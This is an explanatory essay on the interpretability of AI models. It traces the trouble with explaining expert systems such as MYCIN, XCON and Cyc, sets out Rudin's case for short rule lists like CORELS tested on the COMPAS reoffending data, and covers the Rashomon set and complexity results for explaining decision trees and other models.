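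Even the certainty factors need an explanation that the rules don't contain. According to Clancey, the factors in the causal rules generally combine probability with costs and benefits, because they also reflect how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment. A doctor who read such a number as a probability would misunderstand it, just as a reader can misunderstand the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk.

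It is also unclear how many reasons would be enough. Expanding the tetracycline rule into steps, and then expanding each step, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation connects to something they already understand, such as a drug having an undesirable effect on the body. But an explanation can satisfy people without being true. For a long time, medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the sign.

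MYCIN's knowledge base lacks structure that a reader would expect. For example, it does not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One of its rules is a hard-to-read table that divides the protein level in the cerebrospinal fluid into five ranges and lists certainty factors for each type of meningitis. An expert summarised most of the table in one sentence, saying that he thought of viruses when the level was below 40, and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis when it was above 100. He then gave a more general reason, that infection of the meninges stimulates protein production. A program can calculate with the table, but a student would find the expert's summary easier to remember.

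Strategy was harder to notice because it was hidden in the order of the conditions. Rule 535 links alcoholism to two organisms that can cause meningitis. Its conditions come in this order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of a rule's conditions mattered in MYCIN, though it makes no difference in logic when conditions are joined by "and". MYCIN checked them from top to bottom, and each unknown condition could lead to a new goal and new questions. By placing the condition about meningitis before the one about bacteria, the rule's author made MYCIN work from the general diagnosis to the specific one, as a doctor might. The condition about age kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Only the last condition is the evidence that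 the rule is about, but the rule doesn't distinguish it from the others.

MYCIN tried its rules in an order that depended on when people had entered them and had no medical meaning. A student might have wondered why it asked about brain surgery before alcoholism, but there was no medical reason.

### Rules with reasons in NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey and Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, with separate rules for strategy. These meta-rules did not mention any particular disease. One was to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. A separate hierarchy of diseases recorded which causes were unusual. If the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looked up the label "unusual causes", found groups such as the gram-negative rods, and investigated them in turn. It asked whether the patient's defences were weakened in general before looking for a particular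 sign such as a low white blood cell count. Because the plan was written out in rules, NEOMYCIN could give it as the reason for a question.

The reorganisation took many hours of consultation with the original authors, who had to help work out what the conditions in their own rules were for. Clancey warned that this way of writing rules could turn an expert into a taxonomist of his own knowledge. Even afterwards, the order of some meta-rules still reflected an unstated strategy, and NEOMYCIN, like the other systems Clancey compared, did not represent the medical reasons.

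For those reasons, Clancey described a separate program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program related the evidence in each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. MYCIN did not use these explanations to reach a diagnosis. By 1993, Clancey regarded such explanations as rationales constructed after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

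William Swartout's XPLAIN, published in 1983, reversed the process by generating the program from the reasons. The program advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in too high a dose. Swartout wrote down causal facts, such as that high blood calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. He also wrote general principles, such as reducing the dose when a patient has a condition that adds to the drug's danger. An automatic programmer combined these into the program and recorded each step. When a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could use this record to print the causal chain, which was the actual reason that part of the program existed.

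XPLAIN works only in subjects whose mechanisms people know and can use. Most of MYCIN's causal rules concern medical complications that, according to Clancey, are hard to express as physiological processes. Even where doctors know the process, they often cannot observe its steps. They usually use the diagnosis to infer how an organism entered the body, so a program that tried to establish the entry point before the diagnosis would have the order backwards. Someone also has to write and check the causal facts, and XPLAIN could not give reasons for them.

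### The growth of XCON

XCON configured computers, a simpler subject than medicine in the sense that people had designed them. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold VAX-11 computers in many variants, each typically with about 90 components. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that the program took a customer's order, worked out which parts to add or substitute to make the system complete, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. McDermott called it R1, and DEC later called it XCON. DEC's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980.

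XCON was a commercial success. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. DEC also benefited from writing the rules, because its experts sometimes disagreed about the best configuration and had to settle their differences first.

XCON's knowledge base kept growing, however. Some accounts give it about 2,500 rules, probably a figure from the early years. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report 6,200 rules after seven years, about half of which changed every year, or around 12 per working day. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found that the system was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993), who worked on a similar system at AT&T, writes that the most serious drawback of DEC's approach was the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent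 and valid.

Much of this work was needed because DEC kept changing its products, and any model of them would have needed updating. But the form of the rules made each change harder. In the language McDermott used, a rule becomes eligible whenever its conditions match the current state of the problem, and the engine chooses among the eligible rules partly by preferring the most specific one. Suppose one rule puts any device into the next free slot, and a programmer adds another that leaves the slot empty if the device is a disk controller and the cabinet is nearly full. The new rule overrides the old one in those cases, but the text of the old rule does not change, so a programmer who reads only the old rule will predict the wrong result.

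With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs could in principle interact like this. Very few do, but a programmer has to know which ones. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor note that people who write rules usually do not specify what function a rule performs, which is another difficulty similar to Clancey's. They propose keeping a rule's function separate from how the program carries it out.

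*A Knowledge-Based Configurator That Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) notes that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. The developers therefore divided XCON's rules into modules, and each maintainer specialised in part of the product range. DEC also designed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. XCON already configured computers well enough, but DEC wanted to make it easier to change.

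### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. He thought programs like MYCIN failed outside their specialities because they lacked the ordinary knowledge every adult has, and that people would have to write this knowledge down by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his team entered. Nobody can eat while asleep, or remember something that has not happened yet. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in two gives two smaller lumps, but cutting a table in two does not give two tables. Encyclopedias leave out such statements because their writers assume readers know them.

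Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archival research, the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to accumulate about 30 million assertions. That averages 15,000 assertions per person-year, at just under $7 each. Reading all of them at one every five seconds, day and night, would take a person nearly five years.

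The number of assertions is a poor measure of what a knowledge base contains, though. Another of Lenat's examples is that any two professions are likely to be independent unless one is a specialisation of the other. For 10,000 professions, this one rule replaces nearly 50 million separate statements about pairs. A general rule can replace many statements only where they follow a pattern, and common sense is full of exceptions. In a passage that Afflictor reposted as *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, the writer David Auerbach uses the example that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, and a mutant might have five, so Cyc needed a more complicated rule. Auerbach writes that the burden of specifying rules and their exceptions snowballed.

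Cyc's developers dealt with some conflicts by dividing the knowledge into contexts called microtheories. For example, standing up and cheering is good behaviour at a football game but not in a lecture, and who is king of Sweden depends on the year. Statements in different contexts can contradict each other without making the whole knowledge base inconsistent. To answer a question, the engine has to determine which contexts apply, and a reader checking the answer has to know this too.

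The logic also had to be able to express what people mean. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences look alike, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. Logic makes the difference explicit:

- There is a king *x* such that, for each Swede *y*, *x* is *y*'s king.
- For each Swede *y*, there is a mother *x* such that *x* is *y*'s mother.

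Many systems use a simpler format, the knowledge graph, which typically links two things by a relation, as in "Andorra is a country". It is fast but cannot easily express statements about all Swedes, or about what one government hopes another believes. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that an inference engine runs far too slowly if its language can express anything that English can. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem.

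Cyc's solution was to separate how knowledge was stated from how it was used. People wrote assertions in the expressive language, and special-purpose modules did much of the reasoning, each with its own method for one common kind of problem. For example, a module might follow categories from poodle to dog to mammal without a general search through the logic. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, eventually had more than 1,000 of these modules.

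Cyc explains an answer by giving the argument for it, including the assertions used and their sources. Nearly all common-sense knowledge has exceptions, so there may also be arguments against the answer. Cyc weighs the arguments by rules of thumb, such as preferring expert sources to novices. As with MYCIN, the explanation accounts for the conclusion better than for how the system reached it. If one of Cyc's modules supplies a step, a reader can check whether the step follows from the assertions but may need to read the module's code to see how it found the step. The argument also does not show why the search missed a better one.

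### The dispute over Cyc's results

Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy AI must be able to explain itself. A user should be able to ask "Why is that?" repeatedly and get more basic knowledge each time, ending in first principles or accepted facts with known sources. MYCIN could not do this for the tetracycline rule. Lenat and Marcus contrast this standard with the ChatGPT of 2023, which gave a physician a reference to a journal article that did not exist. They also got contradictory answers from it, first that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. They propose a hybrid in which language models work together with a formal reasoner, rather than replacing language models with Cyc.

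Lenat had run Cyc for almost four decades by then, so his account of it was not independent. According to the paper, Cyc can reason in a highly expressive logic in real time, but outsiders have had little chance to test this. Liu says Cycorp's secrecy and insularity made matters worse, and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

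*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more sympathetic. It agrees with Lenat and Marcus that language models are unreliable because they match patterns instead of reasoning, and it supports a different kind of common-sense reasoning program. Yet it calls the reception of Cyc outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system is closed. Because Cyc is closed, even sympathetic researchers had little to build on.

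MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. Doctors could type a request in plain English, and the system was supposed to return suitable patients along with the chain of reasoning behind each choice. The developers had to add new medical information to Cyc and build a new interface. The company's promise of such explanations doesn't show how often the selections were right, or how much they depended on Cyc's common-sense knowledge.

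Secrecy also makes a negative verdict less certain, because Cyc could be better than its public record. But Cycorp had strong reasons to publish any impressive result. The lack of one after 40 years counts against its larger claims, though not against the readability of Cyc's assertions, which nobody seems to dispute.

### Missing reasons, interactions and coverage

Expert systems failed in three ways, each with a different cause and remedy. People often conflate these failures when they take expert systems as proof that readable models cannot handle a complicated subject.

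Missing reasons matter most when someone has to decide whether to follow a rule. If an infection will kill a child and tetracycline could stop it, a doctor who knows the reason for the age limit will prescribe the drug and accept the damage to the teeth. Someone who had read only the rule would not know that it is safe to break. The missing explanation is mainly about medicine, since MYCIN's rules and engine are enough to work out what MYCIN will do. The same gap would remain if researchers could read a neural network perfectly and found that it had learned to avoid tetracycline in children. MYCIN's strategy is different because it affects what the program does and single rules don't reveal it. Clancey had to draw diagrams of the rule base to recover it.

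Interactions among rules were probably a bigger obstacle to explaining XCON than its length. If each of its 6,200 rules took 50 words, a person could read the whole set, about 310,000 words, in about 22 hours, but would still not know which rule takes precedence when several apply. Even MYCIN had a mild form of the problem. Its goal "significance" gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample, so the word no longer had one clear meaning, although each rule still worked. Developers tried to remedy such problems with modules, explicit strategies and stated functions for rules, which organise a knowledge base without necessarily making it shorter.

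A system can be readable and still perform poorly because its rules cover too few cases. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by Coccidioides, a fungus normally found in the San Joaquin Valley. Doctors expected patients with this infection to have travelled to the valley, but these patients had not. Freak winds had carried the fungus to them. MYCIN's rules could not account for this, but an expert could by reasoning about how the disease spreads. Leaving out the reasons behind rules can therefore reduce coverage, because knowledge of mechanisms helps people handle cases that no rule anticipates.

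Cyc's main failure was probably coverage. If common sense consists largely of detail with no shorter description, that detail has to come from somewhere. A language model gets it automatically from training on text, while Cycorp paid people to write it. Cyc shows that this is expensive, but it doesn't show that a knowledge base with enough coverage would be unreadable, because nobody has built one. When Cyc had 5 million assertions, Auerbach reported Lenat's estimate that it would need 100 million to reason like a human. At the project's average rate, writing 100 million would take almost 7,000 person-years, and every new exception could interact with the existing rules.

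## Short rule lists for decisions about people

MYCIN's rules came from interviews with experts. An algorithm can also learn rules from records of past cases, and it can keep the list short by penalizing each extra rule. Rudin recommends such readable models for decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment, where a mistake can do serious harm.

When a model's inputs, called features, are meaningful, such as a person's age or number of past offences, deep neural networks often predict no better than a short list of rules. Some studies of medical records found that a linear model matched a deep network. Many people assume that a readable model must predict worse than a complicated one, which Rudin calls a myth, at least for this kind of data.

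Readability can improve accuracy by helping people find errors in the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project to predict fires and explosions under New York's manholes. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and records of cables from the 1880s, and complicated methods did no better than a linear model. But power engineers could read the linear model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Correcting the data improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm, which made a difference of 1% at most.

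Rudin also prefers readable models because post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases. If they agree with the original model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which 10% are wrong. Rudin's main example of the harm this can do comes from the American courts.

### Predicting new charges in Florida

COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts use in bail and parole decisions. It scores people from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending and needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica had approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race. Rudin objects that the approximation does not show that COMPAS itself uses race, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the released prisoner.

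Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the same records to test whether a readable model could predict as well as COMPAS. Rudin was one of the authors. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has 2–3 prior offences, predict yes.
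3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Daniel, a hypothetical defendant, is 22 and has two prior offences. The first rule does not apply because he is too old. The second does, so the list predicts a new charge and the remaining lines make no difference. If Daniel were 23, the list would predict no new charge.

The researchers trained CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the 6,907 people for testing. The resulting lists, some of which had a fourth rule, were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. The gap is three or four people in a test group of 692, far less than the variation between groups. Neither result is impressive, because 46% of the people faced a new charge, so a model that always predicted no new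 charge would have been right 54% of the time.

Like COMPAS, the list wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black people than for white people, and wrongly predicted no new charge more often for white people. The list does not use race, and when the researchers made race available, none of the best lists used it. But the black people in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for the white people. Readers can see from the rules how these differences could affect the predictions. That does not settle whether the list is fair, but people can argue about it without guessing what the model does.

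A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they have a 1% chance of entering each fact incorrectly, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three facts.

But the tie with COMPAS is weak evidence about complexity. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. The researchers' comparison with larger learned models is more relevant. They trained eight other algorithms, including random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), on the same features and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. However, they ran most of the algorithms with default settings, so careful tuning might have produced a significant difference.

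The results were more mixed on a second task, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and searched. Three of the other methods, including logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability), correctly predicted the most weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS correctly predicted somewhat fewer weapons, with relatively few false alarms. Which is better depends on how people weigh a missed weapon against a needless search.

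### How CORELS finds the best list

Older algorithms choose the most useful-looking rule first, then the next, and never reconsider. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS finds the best possible list and proves that no other list is better. It does this by minimising

*R* = *ℓ* + *λK*

Here *ℓ* is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules (not counting the last line), and *λ* is the penalty for each rule. For the Broward lists, *λ* was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a percent of the 6,217 training cases, or about 31 people, to be worth including.

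The rules come from a set that the researchers prepared in advance. They described each person by 13 yes-or-no features, and a program combined these into about 122 conditions, such as being 18–20 and male. There are about 25 billion possible ordered lists of five conditions and 5 × 10²⁰ of ten. Checking all the ten-condition lists would take a laptop about 21 million years.

CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. The first matching rule decides each case, so later rules cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Every list that begins with the same rules therefore has a total of mistakes and rule penalties at least as high as the total so far.

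Suppose the best complete list found so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, so that *R* = 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. CORELS then tries a beginning with two rules that already misclassify 34.5% of the people. Every list with this beginning has an *R* of at least 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS can drop the beginning, along with about 1.7 million lists of up to five rules that start with it.

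On the Broward data, the most important shortcut uses groups of people with identical features. If 100 people share all 13 features and 40 of them faced a new charge, any model must make the same prediction for all 100, so it will get at least 40 wrong. CORELS adds these unavoidable mistakes to its minimum, which lets it drop many more lists. Without this shortcut, the search ran out of memory after about two hours and was still far from finished. With all its shortcuts, CORELS examined only 28 million beginnings, which took 36 seconds.

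The search ends when no remaining sequence of opening rules could lead to a better list than the best one found. That list is proven optimal only for the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen penalty for each rule. The proof still helps diagnose poor predictions, because it rules out a failed search as the cause.

Longer lists take much more time to find. On a set of New York police stops with 46 conditions, lowering the penalty for each rule from 0.04 to 0.0025 lengthened the best lists from 2 rules to between 6 and 10, and raised the search time from under a second to about 27 minutes. Angelino and colleagues expect that CORELS could have difficulty proving optimality when many relevant features are strongly correlated.

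Such models also take more human work, because someone has to decide which features are meaningful and what form of model counts as readable for the task. Rudin accepts these drawbacks because, for serious decisions, a flawed model would be worse.

### The Rashomon set

CORELS found another good list for Broward County when the researchers allowed only age and prior offences as inputs. This list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy is also comparable to that of COMPAS. The list that classified Daniel predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences because of his age and sex, but this one does not.

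In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models *f* in some class for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ*

*L* is the average loss on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest loss, and *θ* is how much worse a model may be. If the loss is the error rate and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model that is at most one percentage point worse than the best.

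Rudin uses this set to explain why readable models so often match complicated ones in accuracy. If a great many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes the argument geometrically, treating models as points in a space where similar models are close together. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within distance *δ*. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of radius *δ*, it contains at least four simple models, one in each ball. Similarly, if every place in a country is within 10 km of a weather station, any region with room for four separate circles of that radius contains at least four stations.

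This proof depends on simple models being spread closely enough among the complicated ones, which may not be true for a particular dataset. "Simple" can also mean, for example, a lower-degree polynomial, which few judges could read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult in general to prove that a Rashomon set contains a readable model.

They also looked for the effect in 52 public datasets, fitting decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, the training error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while good models made up a shrinking share of all the models available. But the experiments only compared models of the same type, so they do not show how trees or polynomials would do against a neural network.

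Measuring a Rashomon set directly is often impractical. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues, which is to run several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, as they do on the Broward data, the set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

### Where simple models are enough

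Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. A problem is noisy in this sense if the same input can have different outcomes, as with the 100 identical-looking people. A very flexible model is likely to learn accidents of noisy training data, so analysts use less flexible kinds of model. A larger share of these perform about equally well. Image recognition doesn't have this noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin considers language free of it too, and accepts that huge neural networks dominate both fields.

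Language does not fit this division very well. Many different words can follow the same beginning of a sentence, so predicting the next word is noisy, yet large networks do it far better than any short list of rules. A simple model is good enough for a noisy problem only if the predictable part of the outcome follows a simple pattern. Rudin's argument is consistent with this because it applies only where simple models perform nearly as well as complicated ones, but that condition probably matters as much as the noise.

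Rudin argued in 2025 that very sparse models, which have few features or rules, usually perform about as well as black boxes on noisy data in tables. Simple models here include any that fit on a sheet of paper, not just rule lists. One example is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Its curve for age can show the risk of reoffending falling and then levelling off, which a linear model cannot do. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the readable models in the competition performed as well as the others.

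Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and collaborators, who have an interest in the result. Rudin suspects the opposite bias, because papers about new algorithms are easier to publish if they report gains, and researchers put less effort into tuning the older methods they compare against. Developers of readable models face the same temptation. Some independent support exists, at least for Broward County. Angelino and colleagues note that Dressel and Farid later matched COMPAS with a linear model that used only age and prior convictions.

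Short rules are least promising for images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a rule about a few pixels would be both inaccurate and unhelpful. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS is not designed for raw images, though it could combine features that some other program had already extracted. The other program would then do the difficult part. (Rudin also supports neural networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, but these are no longer short lists.)

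*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses how far Rudin's argument applies to medicine. Deep networks led to the major advances in diagnosis from images, and Grote doubts that a decision tree or a linear model could replace them there. The claim that readable models can be just as accurate is empirical, so a new kind of network could refute it for any given task.

Grote nevertheless favours readable models in a moderate form, such as deep networks with some readable components. One reason is that test accuracy can be misleading. Many of the networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on features such as text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders, which may differ at another hospital. A model that is somewhat less accurate in tests but that doctors understand could therefore do better in practice. But Grote's main example, a network that compares mammograms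 with typical cases, does not show whether readability reduces accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.07 less. Grote says it is unclear how a network without the readable part would have done.

### What a short list leaves out

Rudin argues that readers can see what a readable model ignores, in response to the concern that a list of three rules can give the impression that nothing else matters. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to take this into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. Anyone who reads the CORELS list can see that it leaves out the charge too.

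Other omissions are harder to notice. The prediction for Daniel is yes because most of the people in the training data who reached the same rule faced a new charge, but the list does not show whether that was 51% of them or 90%. New charges are also an imperfect measure of new crimes, since some crimes never lead to a charge and some charges are mistaken. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists predict but do not identify causes, so they do not show which policies would reduce crime. A judge could follow every step of the list and still misunderstand its answer. Experiments would be needed to show whether judges make better decisions with such a list.

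### Whether the features had already removed the complexity

The choice of features removed some of the complexity before any algorithm ran. Thirteen yes-or-no features can describe a person in at most 2¹³ = 8,192 ways. The random forest and the other learned models received the same features, so even the most flexible of them was equivalent to a table of at most 8,192 answers. Their failure to beat the list does not show how well they would do with fuller records.

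People had also made the list easier to write by defining the conditions it could use. Specifying three of the 122 available conditions and four predictions takes only about 25 bits, but that figure excludes the work of defining the conditions. ProPublica had divided people into three age groups. Angelino and colleagues used five, with narrower groups for the young, and the first two rules depend on those narrower groups. Long before that, the police and courts had reduced complicated events to a count of prior offences, much as somebody had to define income before the bank could write its loan rule.

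COMPAS uses ten times as many facts as the models built on these 13 features but does no better, which suggests that the 13 features do not leave out much useful information. This is not conclusive, because experts decided how COMPAS should combine those facts, and a learning algorithm might get more out of them. A better test would train a flexible model on everything the courts know about each person and compare it with the best short rule list.

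Probably no model captured most of the complexity, so it was neither avoided nor removed. Whether someone faces a new charge depends on jobs, friendships, police patrols and chance, and most of this is missing from the records. Both the list and COMPAS are wrong about a third of the time. Under Suzuki and Wang's inequality, a model with such a high loss can have a very short explanation. 1a3orn's argument is about models that predict a complicated subject well, so the rule list is not a counterexample to it. The list is still a good reason not to buy a secret model with 130 inputs when three rules predict just as well.

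## Decision trees and formal rules that are hard to question

Daniel, the 22-year-old with two prior offences, can read the Florida rule list and see how it produces its prediction for him. His lawyer may also want to know which facts about him were enough for the prediction, what is the smallest change that would reverse it, and how many other possible defendants would get the same answer. Anyone can answer these questions on paper with three rules, but with several hundred, a computer may not be able to answer them in a reasonable time, even if people can read every rule.

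### Three questions about a small tree

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message in an online discussion:

- Is the message long or short?
  - Long: predict "skips".
  - Short: is the thread new or a follow-up?
    - New: predict "reads".
    - Follow-up: is the author known or unknown?
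      - Known: predict "reads".
      - Unknown: predict "skips".

Suppose a message is short, belongs to a follow-up thread and comes from a known author. The tree tests all three facts and predicts "reads". The length and the author were enough for this, because a short message from a known author gets the same prediction in a new thread. In general, a set of facts *S* is sufficient for the output *f*(*x*) if

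*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *z* that agrees with *x* on the facts in *S*

Changing either the length or the author alone would reverse the prediction, while changing only the thread would have no effect.

The tree predicts "reads" for three of the eight possible messages. We can also count only the messages that share certain facts. For example, the tree predicts "reads" for three of the four short messages. That proportion is a probability only if all combinations of facts are equally common, which is rarely true of real messages.

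### How hard the questions are for different models

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these questions to compare types of model. Their measure is computational complexity, which describes how quickly the work of answering a question grows with the size of the model. For a given question, they call type A strictly more interpretable than type B if the question belongs to a complexity class *K*₁ for models of type A, is at least as hard as every problem in a class *K*₂ for models of type B, and *K*₁ is easier than *K*₂. These are the classes they use:

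- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Doubling the size then multiplies the time by a fixed factor, such as 4 or 8.
- NP contains the problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution but may not be able to find one quickly. If someone proposes a change to an input, it is easy to run the model again and see whether the output differs.
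- coNP is the same for counterexamples. One input with the same facts and a different output proves that those facts are not sufficient. Proving that they are sufficient may mean ruling out every possible counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems where even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a problem in NP or coNP.
- #P contains the problems of counting solutions instead of finding one.

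A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Nobody has proved that fast methods for NP-complete problems don't exist, but most computer scientists believe it. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
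| Are these facts sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set of facts? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs get this output? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin. In the diagrams that Barceló and colleagues study, no path tests the same fact twice. Ordinary trees are a special case, and finding the smallest sufficient set is already NP-complete for them.

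The other questions are easy for trees because each end point covers a known share of the inputs. In the message tree, a quarter of the possible messages are short and in new threads, and an eighth are short follow-ups by known authors, so three eighths get "reads". To find the smallest change, a program works upwards from the end points. At each test it compares two ways of reaching "skips". Staying on the branch the message takes adds no changes, and switching to the other branch adds one. The program keeps the way that needs fewer changes in total and moves up to the next test.

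In a linear model, a program can rank the facts by weight. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings and 2 for a long credit history, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all three has 10 points. Without the job, the total falls to 5, so one change reverses the decision. No single fact is sufficient for approval, but the job and savings together are, because they give 8 points even without the credit history.

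Counting is harder for linear models because the effect of each fact on the decision depends on all the others. But if the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tally how many combinations reach each total. With 60 facts worth up to 100 points each, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations but at most 6,001 totals. Barceló and colleagues also note that a program can quickly approximate the count for any linear model, which is not true of neural networks under standard assumptions.

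The table supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Whether trees or linear models are easier to interpret depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the view that deeper networks are harder to interpret. Under further assumptions, including a limit on the size of the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

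All of these are worst-case results. If a problem is NP-complete, probably no method is fast for every large model, but many particular models may still be easy, and small ones always are. The Florida list uses 13 yes-or-no features, so a program can answer any of the questions by trying all 8,192 descriptions of a person. With 60 features, a computer that tried a billion descriptions per second would need more than 36 years to try them all.

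The definition also leaves out the human reader. It rates trees in general, so a tree with a million end points gets the same rating as one with four. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and don't claim to have the right definition of interpretability.

### Conditions that make no difference

People usually take the path through a tree as the reason for its output. Izza and colleagues show that most of a path can be irrelevant. One of their examples is a tree for classifying tic-tac-toe boards, which came from a tool that searches for the best tree with few branches. The tool's purpose is to produce interpretable models. One path in the tree has five conditions:

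1. There is no X in the centre.
2. There is no X in the top left corner.
3. There is an X in the bottom right corner.
4. There is no X in the bottom left corner.
5. There is an X in the top right corner.

The tree outputs 1, and the two corners with an X are sufficient for that output. Each of the other three squares may or may not contain an X, and the tree outputs 1 for all eight combinations. Three of the five conditions are therefore unnecessary.

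A program can find this by dropping one condition at a time. Without the condition on the centre, the output is still certain to be 1, so the program leaves it out. The same is true of the top left corner. The bottom right corner has to stay, because without it the remaining conditions would allow a board with no X in the centre, top left or bottom right, which gets the output 0. The bottom left can go, and the top right has to stay. Each check is quick, because the program only needs to test whether the remaining conditions exclude every end point with a different output.

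This method produces a sufficient set of facts from which none can be removed without making it insufficient. A different sufficient set might be smaller, and finding the smallest is the NP-complete problem in the table. For most readers, a set without unnecessary conditions is probably good enough.

Unnecessary conditions matter more when the model is about people. In another example, a tree predicts reoffending for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The path tests all three facts, but the prediction would be the same if the person had committed juvenile crimes. Although the path accurately records the tests the program ran, a defendant who read it would wrongly conclude that the clean juvenile record had contributed to the prediction.

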